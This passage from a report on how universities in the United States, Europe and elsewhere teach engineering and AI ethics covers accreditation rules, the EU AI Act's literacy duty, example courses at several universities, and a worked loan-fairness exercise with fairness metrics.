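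Other universities spread the subject across their courses. *Starting with DEI and Ethics* (2026) describes a compulsory first-year series at the University of Denver, which students take alongside their first programming courses. The series uses discussion rather than programming, and 6 of its 18 sessions cover ethics, diversity and inclusion. In *Mapping Ethics Integration Across Engineering Curricula*, a study of the University of Illinois, Wiley (2026) notes that ethics in engineering degrees often varies in structure and visibility. Low visibility is a practical problem with this approach, because a department can lose track of the ethics it teaches when no course has "ethics" in the title.

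New courses on AI and society are also appearing, including one that Rochester Institute of Technology began in 2026. *Colleges ramp up offerings to teach students to be AI ethicists* (Rix, 2026) reported growing interest in courses, certificates and master's programs on AI ethics, some of them for students with little or no background in computer science. Such programs may produce good ethics officers, but a certificate for non-programmers won't reach the 200 programmers Kumar's argument was about.

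Weichert and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of nearly 140 computing instructors, mostly at American universities. Almost two-thirds said the course they taught most often included ethics, but 40 percent agreed that ethics takes students' attention away from core computing courses. The true share who agree may be higher, because the survey invitation mentioned ethics and instructors with no interest in the subject probably ignored it.

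### Who pays

Accreditation sets ethics requirements but provides no money to meet them. Foundations have filled part of the gap. In 2018 Mozilla and three other funders launched a competition offering up to $3.5 million for projects that brought ethics into computer science degrees. *Accreditation and Ethics*, a chapter by Hertz and Rudra in the Mozilla foundation's guide for teachers, reminds departments that ABET-accredited degrees have to assess what students learn about ethics. That requirement gives a department some reason to keep a new module going after its grant ends.

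The main public funder is the federal National Science Foundation, which supported the review by Weichert and colleagues. In April 2025 it announced that it was ending grants that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion, which made its support less dependable. Much teaching about AI bias is close to those subjects. Universities would probably find it harder now than in 2024 to win a federal grant for a course like Denver's, which combines ethics with inclusion. The growth in AI ethics courses that Rix describes came a year after the announcement, so universities have evidently found other reasons to offer them.

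### Whether students feel prepared

The closest look at the ethics training future AI engineers receive in practice is *Left on their Own*, an interview study of 62 second-year master's students in electrical and computer engineering at one large public university in the Midwest. The study focuses on master's students partly because they are more likely than other graduates to go straight into jobs where they lead and make high-level technical decisions.

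The researchers drew a random sample from the full list of students, oversampling women, domestic students and non-Asian students of color. They interviewed 37 people in spring 2022 and 25 in spring 2023, for 60 to 90 minutes each over video. The second group also answered questions about ChatGPT, which had just come out. Only about 12 percent of the students responded to the invitation, but the researchers advertised the interviews as being about engineering education and the profession, without mentioning ethics, so self-selection is less of a worry.

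Most of these students could see the problems with AI. They brought up biased training data, privacy, energy use and artists who are not paid when companies train models on their work. They worried most about misuse, including scams, misinformation and weapons.

They were much less sure what to do about any of it. More than half felt ill-equipped to handle an ethical problem at work, and often they had never considered that they might face one. Others began confidently, including one student who trusted his managers and would take a concern to them first. When the interviewer asked what he would do if they weren't receptive, he said he was probably not equipped to know. Most students were similarly unsure once the interviewer asked them to imagine someone dismissing their concerns. Self-rated confidence therefore seems a poor measure of readiness, since it could disappear after a single follow-up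 question.

Students generally agreed that neither their undergraduate nor their graduate training had prepared them. They described courses so full of technical material that ethics got at most a day in a semester. One had learned as an undergraduate that a good engineer was one with technical knowledge, and that ethics belonged to "the legal team." Kumar wants to get rid of this attitude. Some students shared it, and one said he would be furious to pay for an ethics class, but two-thirds wanted more training in AI ethics.

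The complaints about undergraduate teaching are limited evidence about American universities, because about 74 percent of the students grew up mainly outside the United States and many of them presumably took their first degree abroad. The 2022 group had also spent most of the first year of their master's studying remotely because of the pandemic. The study covers one department and reports most of its findings as "many" or "most" students, so it cannot show how common these gaps are elsewhere. The researchers believe the variety of people they interviewed makes the findings relevant to engineering master's programs across the country. That is plausible for the general pattern, but students at a university with a compulsory AI ethics course could well give different answers.

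The pattern fits what ABET measures. These students could often recognize a problem and say why it mattered, which is roughly what the ethics outcomes require. They lacked a plan for the conversation after a manager says no. The students Pappas and Berne studied rehearsed that conversation in class, so a program can teach it, but it can also earn accreditation without doing so.

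## What Europe requires and how its universities respond

No single authority sets ethics requirements for Europe's engineering degrees. The European Union leaves the content of teaching to its member states, so programs mainly follow requirements set by a national accreditation body and their own university. They can also seek a voluntary European label. Since 2025, EU law has required employers to address their staff's understanding of AI, but this requirement does not cover degrees.

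### The European label and the national bodies

EUR-ACE is a quality label for engineering degrees, run by the European Network for Accreditation of Engineering Education (ENAEE). ENAEE authorizes national agencies to award the label to degrees they accredit, and accredits none itself. Its *EUR-ACE® Framework Standards and Guidelines* sets out what graduates must be able to do in eight areas, and ethics comes under "Making Judgements." Bachelor's graduates must be able to reach judgments "that include reflection on relevant social and ethical issues." Master's graduates must also be able to do this with incomplete information and reflect on the responsibilities that come with using their own knowledge.

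The master's version is closer to working life, where an engineer rarely knows how many callers gave up on her appointment line. But both versions require reflection, and she could reflect on the 20 percent error rate and still release the system on Friday. Another outcome, the ability to apply codes of practice and safety regulations, relates more directly to conduct.

ENAEE lets universities choose how to teach the required outcomes, but a program must show that its modules together achieve them. The curriculum must state what students should learn in each module and how teachers assess it, and ENAEE recommends second marking and outside scrutiny of grades. The label therefore checks learning, at least on paper. However, if ethical reflection is one of several things a design project assesses, a student could pass with an excellent motor and a poor paragraph about the people who will use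 it. None of the outcomes mentions AI, as ENAEE approved them in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

France's accreditor, the Commission des titres d'ingénieur (CTI), has more power. Anyone in France may work as an engineer, but the law protects the title "ingénieur diplômé," and only CTI can evaluate schools for the right to award it. *Place of ethics in French engineering school accreditation* (Serreau, 2021) examined CTI's 2020 criteria and found that every engineering degree must aim to develop 14 abilities, three of which directly concern ethics or related fields. The key wording is "identify ethical responsibilities." The criteria mention ethics as a subject of training seven times in 59 pages.

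French degrees can place ethical duties in a corporate setting. In one entry in the files of France compétences, which keeps the national register of qualifications, graduates are expected to identify ethical and professional responsibilities while carrying out solutions that achieve the company's objectives. The needs of society are listed separately. If a company's release deadline conflicted with those needs, an engineer would have to work out for herself what to do.

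CTI requires schools to assess what students have learned about ethics, but Serreau found that CTI's self-evaluation guide did not state this clearly, although CTI did recommend that schools define the hours and credits. A school preparing for a review could easily conclude that a timetable is the evidence it needs, and CTI would then be checking what schools teach rather than what students learn. Serreau asks whether CTI should verify more rigorously how schools assess this learning.

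CTI has looked at what working engineers care about, which ABET does not require American programs to do. *Penser l'éthique pour une école d'ingénieur* (Didier, 2025) quotes a CTI text, last amended in 2014, that expresses disappointment at how little importance engineers gave to awareness of values such as sustainable development. CTI had expected better because it and the schools were paying more attention to the subject. The finding is awkward for CTI, which relies on schools to instill those values, though it concerns engineers' opinions and not their conduct.

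More recently, CTI devoted its February 2025 annual conference to training engineers "in and through" AI, and its president, Claire Peyratout, called for engineers who are competent, creative and ethically responsible. Judging by Loria's *Éthique, pédagogie*, a press report on the event, much of the discussion was about how students should use AI tools and how schools should then grade them, questions that also preoccupy Chinese universities.

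In Britain, the Engineering Council sets the learning outcomes and licenses professional institutions to accredit degrees against them. The fourth edition of its standard, from 2020, requires graduates to "make reasoned ethical choices informed by professional codes of conduct." This goes a step beyond reflection, because programs have to show that their students can make such choices. Students will usually do so in writing, though, about a dilemma in which they have nothing to lose.

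### What the AI Act asks of employers

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers "providers," which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers," which use them. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that both originally had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf. According to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*, national market surveillance authorities are responsible for enforcement.

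The Commission then tried to drop the duty. Under its "digital omnibus," a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI rules, the Commission and national governments would only have had to encourage AI literacy. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed a softer duty instead, which survived almost word for word. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires employers to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy," but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026.

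The original article specified a result, a sufficient level of literacy, although employers only had to do their best to reach it. Now an employer can comply by making a suitable effort, whatever its staff learn. Legislators argued that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organization and burdened small firms in particular. The second reason is better, because the original article already required employers to consider people's experience and the context in which they would use the system. A bakery with a chatbot never had to provide the same training as a company that builds medical software.

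Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that employers do not need standardized training, outside certificates or a designated AI officer. But it also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results, and it advises organizations to keep records of their training. Its suggested program has three stages and mentions ethics by name only in the last, as one possible focus of training for particular roles.

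None of this requires a university to teach its students AI literacy. Article 4 concerns an organization's staff and the people who operate AI for it, and students are normally neither. The amending law is also based on the EU treaty's article on the single market, which is a basis for regulating products and companies rather than curricula. Its preamble describes AI literacy as starting in education, but the two competence frameworks it cites are for citizens in general and for schools. Article 4 therefore requires a university that uses AI to sort applications to support the AI literacy of its admissions staff, but not of the computing students who may later build such systems.

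The article could still influence degrees indirectly. It requires employers to take account of their staff's education, so a graduate who has studied AI's risks may need less training at work. It also applies to Chinese and American providers that sell AI systems in the EU, because the Act's scope provision, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers such providers wherever they are based. It is unclear whether employers have started to ask universities for such graduates, and a duty to make an effort gives them little reason to.

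A less noticed part of the omnibus may matter more to the engineer with the appointment line. To find out whether a system fails one ethnic group more often than another, a team may need data on ethnicity, which European privacy law tightly restricts. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extends this permission, with strict safeguards, to deployers and to other kinds of AI system, but the permission creates no obligation to check for bias. An engineer who wants to check now has a clearer legal route, though what she learned earlier partly determines whether she will want to.

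### Twelve credits at TU Berlin

Technische Universität Berlin has a more definite rule than any of these bodies, requiring every student to complete at least 12 credits on the wider context and consequences of their work before graduating. Its interest in the subject goes back to 1946, when the Allies re-established it after its work for the German war effort. At the opening, the British general Eric Nares called for "a home of true education and not mere technology." The university introduced the regulations behind this requirement in 2021 and expanded them in 2023, according to Derda and Wedel (2026), in *Educating Future Engineers to be Responsible Citizens*.

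A European credit represents 25 to 30 hours of work, including private study, so 12 credits come to at least 300 hours, or about 7 percent of a typical three-year bachelor's degree. Computing societies in the United States recommend roughly the same share of core hours for ethics and society, but universities there don't have to follow the recommendation.

The 12 credits are not 12 credits of ethics, however. Students have to learn to place their knowledge in a historical, social and cultural context, and to consider the ethical consequences of their actions so that they can contribute to sustainable development. The planned revision of the mechanical engineering degree shows how this might work:

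- An existing introductory module grows by 3 credits to cover the basics.
- Students choose 6 credits from an area covering sustainability, ethics, transfer and social issues.
- A 6-credit team project takes on extra requirements, and presumably supplies the remaining 3 credits.

Three of the project's five extra requirements are explicitly about sustainability, and the other two are critical thinking and self-reflection. A team designing an energy-saving machine could meet much of this without asking whom the machine might injure. The elective area may leave a similar gap if students can fill it with sustainability courses alone.

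AI comes in elsewhere, in the degree's information technology electives, which would split into programming and "AI and data competence," with students choosing modules from both. The aim is for students to learn to handle AI reflectively, but a module on data skills may not include testing a model for bias. In the one AI exercise that Derda and Wedel describe in detail, medical engineering students asked ChatGPT a question with and without a length limit, then looked for errors and gaps in the answers. This is good practice in skepticism and useful for engineers who will work with AI tools, but the students don't have to decide whether a system of their own is fit to release.

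The faculty does not want to rely on electives, because students may then learn about society separately from engineering. Its plan to avoid this, the ENG+ framework, has two parts. The first changes existing engineering courses. Teachers make the ethical questions already in their material more visible, get training if they have never taught such questions, or bring in a specialist for a unit of two to six hours. The second adds new courses. Engineers and humanities scholars teach some of these together, and some lead to a certificate in ethics or sustainability.

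Derda and Wedel acknowledge several obstacles. Some teachers think they should teach only technology, and those willing to teach ethics lack time. Budget cuts and hiring freezes have slowed everything down. Derda and Wedel also accept that some subjects, such as basic mathematics, don't suit ethical discussion and that forcing it in does not help students. Self-selection is again a risk, because the certificates may attract people who were already interested, which would make certificate holders a poor group in which to measure the effect of the teaching.

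No systematic data exist yet on what students learn from the reforms. The main evidence of success is that students have steadily taken part in planning them, and that students on one course insisted on an elective area of this kind and got it before the university's rule. This shows demand among the students who join committees. Derda helped lead the changes as vice dean, so the article is an insider's account, though it includes a good deal of bad news.

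### A separate course at Delft, and a project at Amsterdam

Delft University of Technology, in the Netherlands, instead made ethics courses compulsory for its engineering students. Three of its teachers, Ibo van de Poel, Henk Zandvoort and Michiel Brumsen, described the courses in 2001, two decades before Berlin's rule. Van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers of Eindhoven later developed a method for teaching ethics that they called the ethical cycle. Students state the moral problem, analyze the facts and interests, list the possible actions, judge them from several ethical viewpoints, and then reflect on the result, returning to earlier steps where necessary.

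For the appointment line, the step of listing actions would probably help most. A student who has to write down every option before judging any of them is more likely to think of a human operator as a fallback than one who only answers yes or no to "Should we release on Friday?"

A compulsory course reaches every student and doesn't depend on a machine-learning lecturer's enthusiasm. It is also listed on the timetable, so the department can't lose track of it. The drawback, which worries the Berlin faculty, is that students may not apply the ethics outside that course. Berlin's approach deals with that problem but needs many more cooperative teachers. Nobody has compared the two universities' graduates, so it is unclear which approach is better.

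Neither approach was designed for people who specialize in AI. *AI Governance in Higher Education*, whose authors work mostly at European universities, says that engineers learn to build AI, social scientists to assess it and lawyers to govern it, with too little contact among them. It proposes a semester course organized around five ways AI systems go wrong: bad data, badly specified goals, failure to generalize to new conditions, human misuse, and weak oversight. The list suits engineers because they can test for each item. The paper also acknowledges that the field lacks solid evidence on which teaching methods work.

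The University of Amsterdam's master's in AI has taught part of this material as technical work, in a course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency. Ana Lucic and colleagues, who ran the course, described it in 2022. It carries six credits, or about 168 hours at the Dutch rate of 28 hours per credit. Groups of students take a published algorithm, such as one meant to make a model's decisions fairer, and try to reproduce its results. In the course's second year, a journal accepted nine of their reports, so people outside the university had checked some of the work.

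This project comes closer than an essay on fairness would to teaching the skill that the appointment line calls for. A student who has seen a published fairness method fail to work as claimed has a reason to distrust a single reassuring number. The project gives her less practice in persuading a manager who likes that number.

### Help for teachers

British teachers who want to cover that second part can use the Engineering Ethics Toolkit from the Engineering Professors' Council, which represents engineering academics. The toolkit offers case studies and guidance on writing new ones, but the council cannot require anyone to use it. The council also trains teachers, which addresses one of the obstacles in Berlin. It announced a free online workshop for 17 November 2026 with the Online Ethics Center at the University of Virginia, on teaching with the cases and having students write their own.

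The Engineering Professors Council's announcement, *Developing Engineering Ethics scenarios* (2026), argues that engineers need to know codes and principles but also need the confidence and skill to act when values compete. It recommends role-play and simulation, which it says are still relatively uncommon in engineering education. In Rest's terms, the toolkit is meant to teach carrying through, which the accreditation outcomes largely omit. Teachers who think they should teach only technology probably won't sign up for a free ethics workshop.

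### The three regions compared

Rules about teaching are easy to verify by checking that a course exists, but students can take the course and learn nothing. Rules about learning address the right goal, but programs can more easily appear to meet them because they largely choose their own evidence. Berlin's 12-credit requirement combines the two approaches. The regulation states what students should learn to do, including considering the ethical consequences of their actions, but to graduate it requires only that they complete the credits. None of the degree requirements in the table makes a university find out how its graduates behave at work.

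| | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the rule** | National government, with universities deciding most of the detail | ABET, for degrees that seek accreditation | National bodies such as CTI and the Engineering Council; ENAEE for the optional label; some universities |
| **What is compulsory** | An engineering ethics course in professional master's degrees in engineering | Ethics among the outcomes of accredited degrees, with no minimum hours | Ethics among the outcomes of accredited degrees; at TU Berlin, 12 credits on society, ethics and sustainability |
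| **How AI enters** | Policy on AI graduate training; ethics review of risky AI projects | Fairness in accredited data science degrees; new criteria for AI degrees | University courses; Article 4, for employers only |
| **What is checked** | Mostly teaching: whether students take the course | Learning, by measures each program chooses | Learning, for accreditation and the label; credits passed, at TU Berlin; employers' efforts, under Article 4 |

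## How a course or an embedded module works

Under the rules in all three regions, universities decide most of what an ethics course contains. To find out what students are taught, researchers read either syllabi or articles that teachers publish about their own courses. Neither source is a random sample. Teachers who write about their ethics courses probably care about them more than most teachers do.

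### What the courses cover

Syllabus studies began before ChatGPT. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020), in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, looked at university courses on technology ethics in general. The same researchers studied AI courses in *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020). The title refers to how technical courses often treat ethics, as a topic to cover if there is time left.

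The broadest recent review, *AI ethics education* (Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026), covers 43 publications on university teaching that appeared before August 2024.

| Topic | Publications that include it (of 43) |
|---|---|
| Ethical concepts and reasoning | 31 |
| Bias and fairness | 27 |
| Social impact, harms and sustainability | 18 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 15 |
| Transparency and explainability | 10 |
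| Accountability | 9 |
| Governance and regulation | 9 |
| Security and safety | 9 |
| Trust and human oversight | 2 |

Twenty-one of the publications are at least partly conceptual essays, so the table is a better guide to what teachers think is worth covering than to what happens in class. Hillis and colleagues suggest that bias and fairness rank so high partly because teachers can easily find cases and materials on them.

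AI safety gets much less attention. *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) sorted the contents of 24 AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025 into 285 topics. Only nine, about 3 percent, concerned future scenarios such as artificial general intelligence or the singularity, where loss of control would mostly fall. (The environmental effects of AI also came up nine times.) A teacher might cover loss of control under another heading, such as risk assessment, but a student who meets it only alongside the singularity could easily take it for science fiction. Hooper found the syllabi through Google, and 14 of the 24 came from departments outside science and engineering, so engineering students may be taught a somewhat different mix of topics.

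None of these studies counts misuse or evaluation separately, so both are harder to trace. Some courses cover misuse, usually through deepfakes or misinformation. The best example of teaching evaluation is in an earlier review by Wiese, Patil and colleagues (2025), also titled *AI ethics education*. It describes Julia Stoyanovich's course on responsible data science, in which students work in pairs to audit an automated decision system of their choice. This is close to what the engineer with the appointment line needed to do.

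Wiese and colleagues analyzed 25 papers from 2018 to early 2023, many of them about schoolchildren. Risk was the most common topic, ahead of bias and privacy, but teachers often used the word without naming a particular harm. Most of the papers on risk dealt with how people deploy and use AI rather than how engineers plan and design it. This emphasis is odd for engineering students, who will have the most influence at the design stage.

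### How teachers teach and grade it

Lectures are the most common teaching method in the 43 publications that Hillis and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 23. Case discussions appear in 18, hands-on projects or labs in 12, written reflection in 11, group work in 8 and role-play or simulation in 6. Most teachers who lecture also use another method. Wiese and colleagues found more hands-on work and discussion and fewer lectures, though they point out that people rarely publish papers about lectures and exams.

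*Ethics in AI Engineering Education* (Perez-Medina, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 studies from 2021 to May 2025 for the American Society for Engineering Education. Fourteen describe a whole course, nine a series of class sessions, one a workshop and one a single activity. Only eight come from engineering or computing. They include a programming module with a case study on COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and a class in which students explore and report real failures using the AI Incident Database.

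The review is less useful on AI ethics training than its title suggests, because several of the studies are about students' own use of AI. One of the eight engineering studies was about using ChatGPT in a fluid dynamics lab, and others in the wider set were about plagiarism or automated essay scoring.

Teachers seldom assess rigorously what students have learned. Hillis and colleagues found surveys in 15 of the 43 publications they reviewed, assignments or exams in 6, and interviews with students in 3. Some authors list what students "will understand" by the end of a course but offer no evidence that they did. A fifth of the papers Wiese and colleagues read reported no assessment, and only three set out explicit learning objectives. Perez-Medina and colleagues found a control group in only 5 of the 25 studies they reviewed.

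This is a problem for students as well as researchers. Wiese and colleagues discuss a course whose teacher concluded that students could apply ethical principles to an AI agent they were building. Wiese and colleagues object that people vary in how well they apply principles, so students need feedback on how well they did it, not just on whether they did.

### A standalone course

A 2022 computing ethics course at UMBC, a public university in Maryland, is one example of a standalone course. Students start by learning a method for ethical analysis. They fill in a worksheet that guides them through the steps, read a textbook chapter on the subject, and write their first analysis. They then have a class on ethical argument, with a reading by the philosopher James Moor, who held that people should judge a policy by its consequences as long as it is also just.

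The course then takes up a new topic at almost every meeting. Within about three weeks, students cover privacy in phone apps, AI and jobs, cyber warfare, bias in AI, under-represented groups in science, and household devices that connect to the internet. They also hand in a second ethical analysis in that time. Buechley's *Social & Ethical Issues in Computing*, at the University of New Mexico, has a similar range, with two 50-minute classes a week on privacy, security, professional codes, algorithmic bias and social media.

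The main advantage of this format is that students use one method repeatedly. A student who has analyzed a privacy case can take the same steps with a biased model. But each subject gets little time. The UMBC schedule has one meeting on bias in AI, and the readings are articles about biased systems. Such a class can teach a student that an appointment line might fail callers with some accents, but probably not how to test for it.

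Many students get less time than this. Perez-Medina and colleagues cite a survey of European universities in which 36 percent taught no computer ethics. Of those that taught it, 67 percent gave it ten hours or less per semester.

### An embedded module

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, which the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and her colleagues described in 2019, is the best-known model for putting ethics inside technical courses. Philosophers do most of the work, usually doctoral students or recent graduates. A module typically takes shape in this order:

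1. The philosopher meets the professor of a technical course, and they look for an ethical question that the course's own material raises.
2. The philosopher prepares a session on that question and teaches it, usually in a single class meeting, with a discussion or exercise as well as some explanation.
3. Students complete a short assignment in which they apply the ideas to a technical problem.

Grading is a weak point of embedded teaching. The ethics assignment is a small part of a grade that mostly reflects technical work, so a student can do badly on it and still do well in the course. This also makes a module's effect hard to study. Hillis and colleagues found that when teachers used course grades as evidence of learning, readers could not always separate the ethics from the rest of the grade.

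The main argument for embedding ethics in technical classes is that seeing it there teaches students that ethical thinking is part of computing. Fiesler, Muzny and colleagues give this as one of their reasons in *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes*, and they would start with the first programming course. Teachers often worry that ethics will push out technical content. Skirpan, Beard and colleagues (2018) tried several ethics activities in a course on human-centered computing and reported strong student interest and no loss of core material.

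Some universities would rather have computer scientists teach the modules, according to *What Do We Teach When We Teach Embedded Ethics?* They would not need to hire philosophers, and students might be persuaded that ethics is their own professor's concern. But the professor would have to be able to lead a discussion with no agreed answer. Hao He's interviews in China showed that engineers and philosophers can each lack the other's skills. One way to address this is for them to prepare the session together, as at Harvard.

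### Michigan's public welfare watchdogs

The University of Michigan has tried both a short module and a longer course on public welfare responsibilities. In each, students practice raising the alarm about a technology that worries them.

The module came first, in fall 2021. Davis, Finelli and Cech (2022) describe two 50-minute sessions near the end of a one-credit course with 47 students. The sessions introduced electrical engineering master's students to their responsibilities as engineers. Before the first session, students read an opinion piece on engineers' duties to the public and answered a survey about their earlier ethics training. In class, they went through the code of ethics of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, and picked out what surprised them. Then, in groups of three or four, they compared their past ethics training.

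For homework, students described an incident in which more training would have helped. One student had heard coworkers discuss something unethical and had done nothing, assuming it would sort itself out, but it became a huge problem for the company. In the second session, students discussed these incidents and the instructor presented research on ethics training.

The final, graded assignment was a two-paragraph opinion piece, social media post or letter to the editor. Students had to describe an ethical issue in their own field, explain why it concerned them, and say who should be told and who should act. They wrote most often about AI, especially self-driving vehicles. One student wanted a home security camera company to store footage in customers' homes instead of on its own servers. Some students looked to government or public pressure for action, while others looked to engineers themselves.

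Students seem to have been more likely to do the work when it was graded. Only 16 of the 47 answered the ungraded question about the reading, while 39 handed in the final assignment.

*Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) describes the longer version, a one-credit elective in fall 2024. Eleven master's students and five undergraduates met for two hours a week over seven weeks. The first two weeks covered what engineers owe the public. Students compared the IEEE code with the ethics statements of companies such as Google, Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and looked for what the companies had left out.

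Weeks three and four covered what stops engineers from acting. Some obstacles are institutional, such as company training focused mostly on avoiding lawsuits, and others are cultural, such as the belief that public welfare is not "real" engineering. Few ethics courses spend time on these obstacles, though studying them is useful preparation for telling a manager that a release should wait.

In week five, students analyzed how published opinion pieces worked, then outlined their own. The finished piece was about 750 words long and needed three to five references, a reply to one or two likely objections, and a call for a named party to take a specific action. Week six covered whistleblowing, including its risks and the legal protections for engineers in different jobs. Groups received examples of wrongdoing and planned whom to approach, such as a supervisor, a company hotline, or a regulator.

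In the last week, each pair of students gave a four- to five-minute talk to an imagined audience, such as legislators or technology executives, on topics that included deepfakes and discriminatory hiring software. The teachers graded the talks on clarity and organization, and on how well the students described the problem, supported their case, answered objections and proposed a solution.

The whistleblowing exercise prepares students for a manager who dismisses their concerns, which the master's students interviewed in the Midwest were not ready for. The opinion piece is less relevant to that situation. An engineer who doubts a system's error rate should normally talk to several people before she writes to a newspaper, and talking to a reluctant manager takes different skills from writing an opinion piece. Both versions teach students to report a fault, but neither gives them practice in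 finding one by testing a system.

### Cost, reach and the risk of looking like an extra

Of the two Michigan versions, the module reached more students, but the elective gave each one more time. The module offered 47 students 100 minutes each, or about 78 student-hours. The elective offered 16 students 14 hours each, or 224 student-hours, almost three times as much. Students chose to take the elective, and Cech and Finelli suspect that those who did were more committed to public welfare than the average student.

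A compulsory standalone course reaches every student and covers the subject in depth, but the department has to find a teacher and make room in the degree. An embedded module needs no new course and reaches everyone in the class. Hillis and colleagues think these low administrative barriers help explain why embedded teaching is more common in the publications they reviewed, with 23 describing it and 11 describing standalone teaching. Embedding also creates less visible work, because somebody has to prepare a different module for each course and keep it current.

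Teaching across departments can also create administrative problems. Finelli, an engineer, and Cech, a sociologist, believe their partnership contributed to the course's success. But Cech could not count the course toward her teaching load because it belonged to a different college of the university, and an arrangement that depends on unpaid teaching is hard to copy.

Ethics can look like an extra in either format. A one-credit elective is easy to skip, and Cech and Finelli acknowledge that a separate course keeps "technical" and "social" work divided. They would start by making their own course compulsory. But embedding ethics in another course does not guarantee a better reception. The Michigan module was part of a course on succeeding in graduate school, which also covered time management and imposter syndrome, so students still studied ethics apart from circuits and algorithms. One student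 told Davis and colleagues that professional responsibility usually felt "shoehorned in to check a box," and wanted it in the technical courses instead.

Hillis and colleagues found no study that directly compared embedded and standalone teaching of AI ethics. The closest they could cite was a 2020 study of business ethics postgraduates, which found no significant difference in how effective students thought the two formats were. Students' comments suggested that standalone courses were better for theory and embedded ones for practical decisions. This modestly favors embedding for engineers, since the main concern is what they do with real systems, but the evidence is the opinions of business students.

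### One assignment, worked through

A short exercise about loans would fit either a course or an embedded module. A lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. If everyone received a loan, 50 in A and 20 in B would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those 70 people.

The model with no errors approves half of group A and only a fifth of group B, though many students will feel that such a model must be fair. If the lender instead approves 35 people in each group, giving priority to those who would repay, it still makes 70 loans. In group A, all 35 loans go to people who will repay, and the lender refuses the other 15 who would have repaid. Group B has only 20 people who would repay, so its other 15 loans go to people who will default.

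The student first checks both rules against common measures of fairness, each of which requires some rate to be the same in both groups.

| Measure | Rate that must be equal | Perfect predictor | 35 loans per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants approved | A 50%, B 20%: fails | A 35%, B 35%: meets |
| Equal opportunity | Share of repayers approved | A 100%, B 100%: meets | A 70%, B 100%: fails |
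| Equalized odds | Share of repayers approved, and share of defaulters approved | A 100% and 0%, B 100% and 0%: meets | A 70% and 0%, B 100% and 19%: fails |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | A 100%, B 100%: meets | A 100%, B 57%: fails |

A better model cannot remove the conflict. Suppose a rule satisfies equalized odds, so that it approves the same share *r* of repayers and the same share *d* of defaulters in both groups. Its approval rate is then 0.5*r* + 0.5*d* in group A and 0.2*r* + 0.8*d* in group B. These are equal only if 0.3*r* = 0.3*d*, so the rule would have to approve defaulters at the same rate as repayers (*r* = *d*). A lottery or lending to everybody would do that, but neither uses information about who will repay.

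The student therefore has to decide whether the lender should equalize approval rates or approve whoever is predicted to repay, and defend that decision to the people who lose by it. Under equal approval rates, 15 people in group A miss out on loans they would have repaid, and the number of loans repaid falls from 70 to 55. The rule is meant to help group B, but the 15 members of that group who default are also worse off if they end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

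However, group B's low repayment rate may result from past exclusion from jobs and credit, in which case the perfect predictor would carry that disadvantage forward. But equal approval rates generally require a different cutoff for each group, which lending law may forbid.

In a good answer, the student would also question the numbers. Real lenders don't have perfect predictors, and they have repayment records only for people they approved. If a lender approved few people from group B, the figure of 20 could be badly wrong. The figure also depends on the loan terms. Some of the other 80 applicants might repay a smaller loan, or the same amount over a longer period, so the student could recommend changing those terms as well as the cutoff.

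Hillis and colleagues recommend grading this kind of task with an explicit rubric that gives students credit for identifying the ethical issues, weighing competing values, justifying a recommendation and admitting what they don't know. Two students who chose opposite rules could then both earn full marks, while a student who only filled in the table correctly would not.

### Whether such exercises shrink ethics to metrics

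Critics object that technical fields prefer what they can measure, so their treatment of ethics can end up "reducing society to metrics," as Wiese and colleagues put it. The loan exercise is open to this criticism. It gives students the groups to compare and the number of people who would repay, and approval is the only outcome at stake. Students could complete the table and believe they had dealt with fairness without asking who profits from the loans or why the groups differ. Instructors are also tempted to focus on the arithmetic because it is much easier to grade than judgment.

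Wiese and colleagues note that metrics can help hold algorithms accountable. The appointment line's fault, for example, shows up only in the numbers. Wiese and colleagues also found that teachers who introduced bias as a technical matter usually went on to discuss its effects on people. The loan table shows that the measures disagree, so students have to make the moral choice themselves.

This defense works only if the assignment continues after the table. Consistent with this, *What Do We Teach When We Teach Embedded Ethics?* concludes that existing modules, most of which focus on biased algorithms, already contain material for discussing engineers' responsibilities within larger political and social structures, but that teachers leave it implicit. In the loan exercise, a teacher could make it explicit by asking why only 20 people in group B would repay.

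## How simulations, role-play and games work and what they achieve

Teachers use simulations, role-play and games to bring some of the conditions of engineering work into the classroom. An engineer at work is more likely to have incomplete figures, a deadline and a manager who wants a particular result than a student working through the loan exercise, who has all the figures, plenty of time and nothing to gain from either answer.

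### What these methods add to a case discussion

In an ordinary case discussion, students read about a decision and say what the engineers should have done. If the case is the Challenger launch, nobody has a reason to defend the decision, since everyone knows how it ended. In a role-play, the teacher assigns students interests to represent, so one student has to argue for the launch and the others have to answer her.

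Players may also have different information, as colleagues do. Tech Policy Press' *Leveling Up to Responsible AI Through Simulations* describes a session at Fordham Law School in April 2024 where scholars, reporters and programmers simulated shipping an AI product under Agile, a way of writing software in short, fast cycles. Agile developers tend to share information only with those who need it, so nobody can judge the system as a whole.

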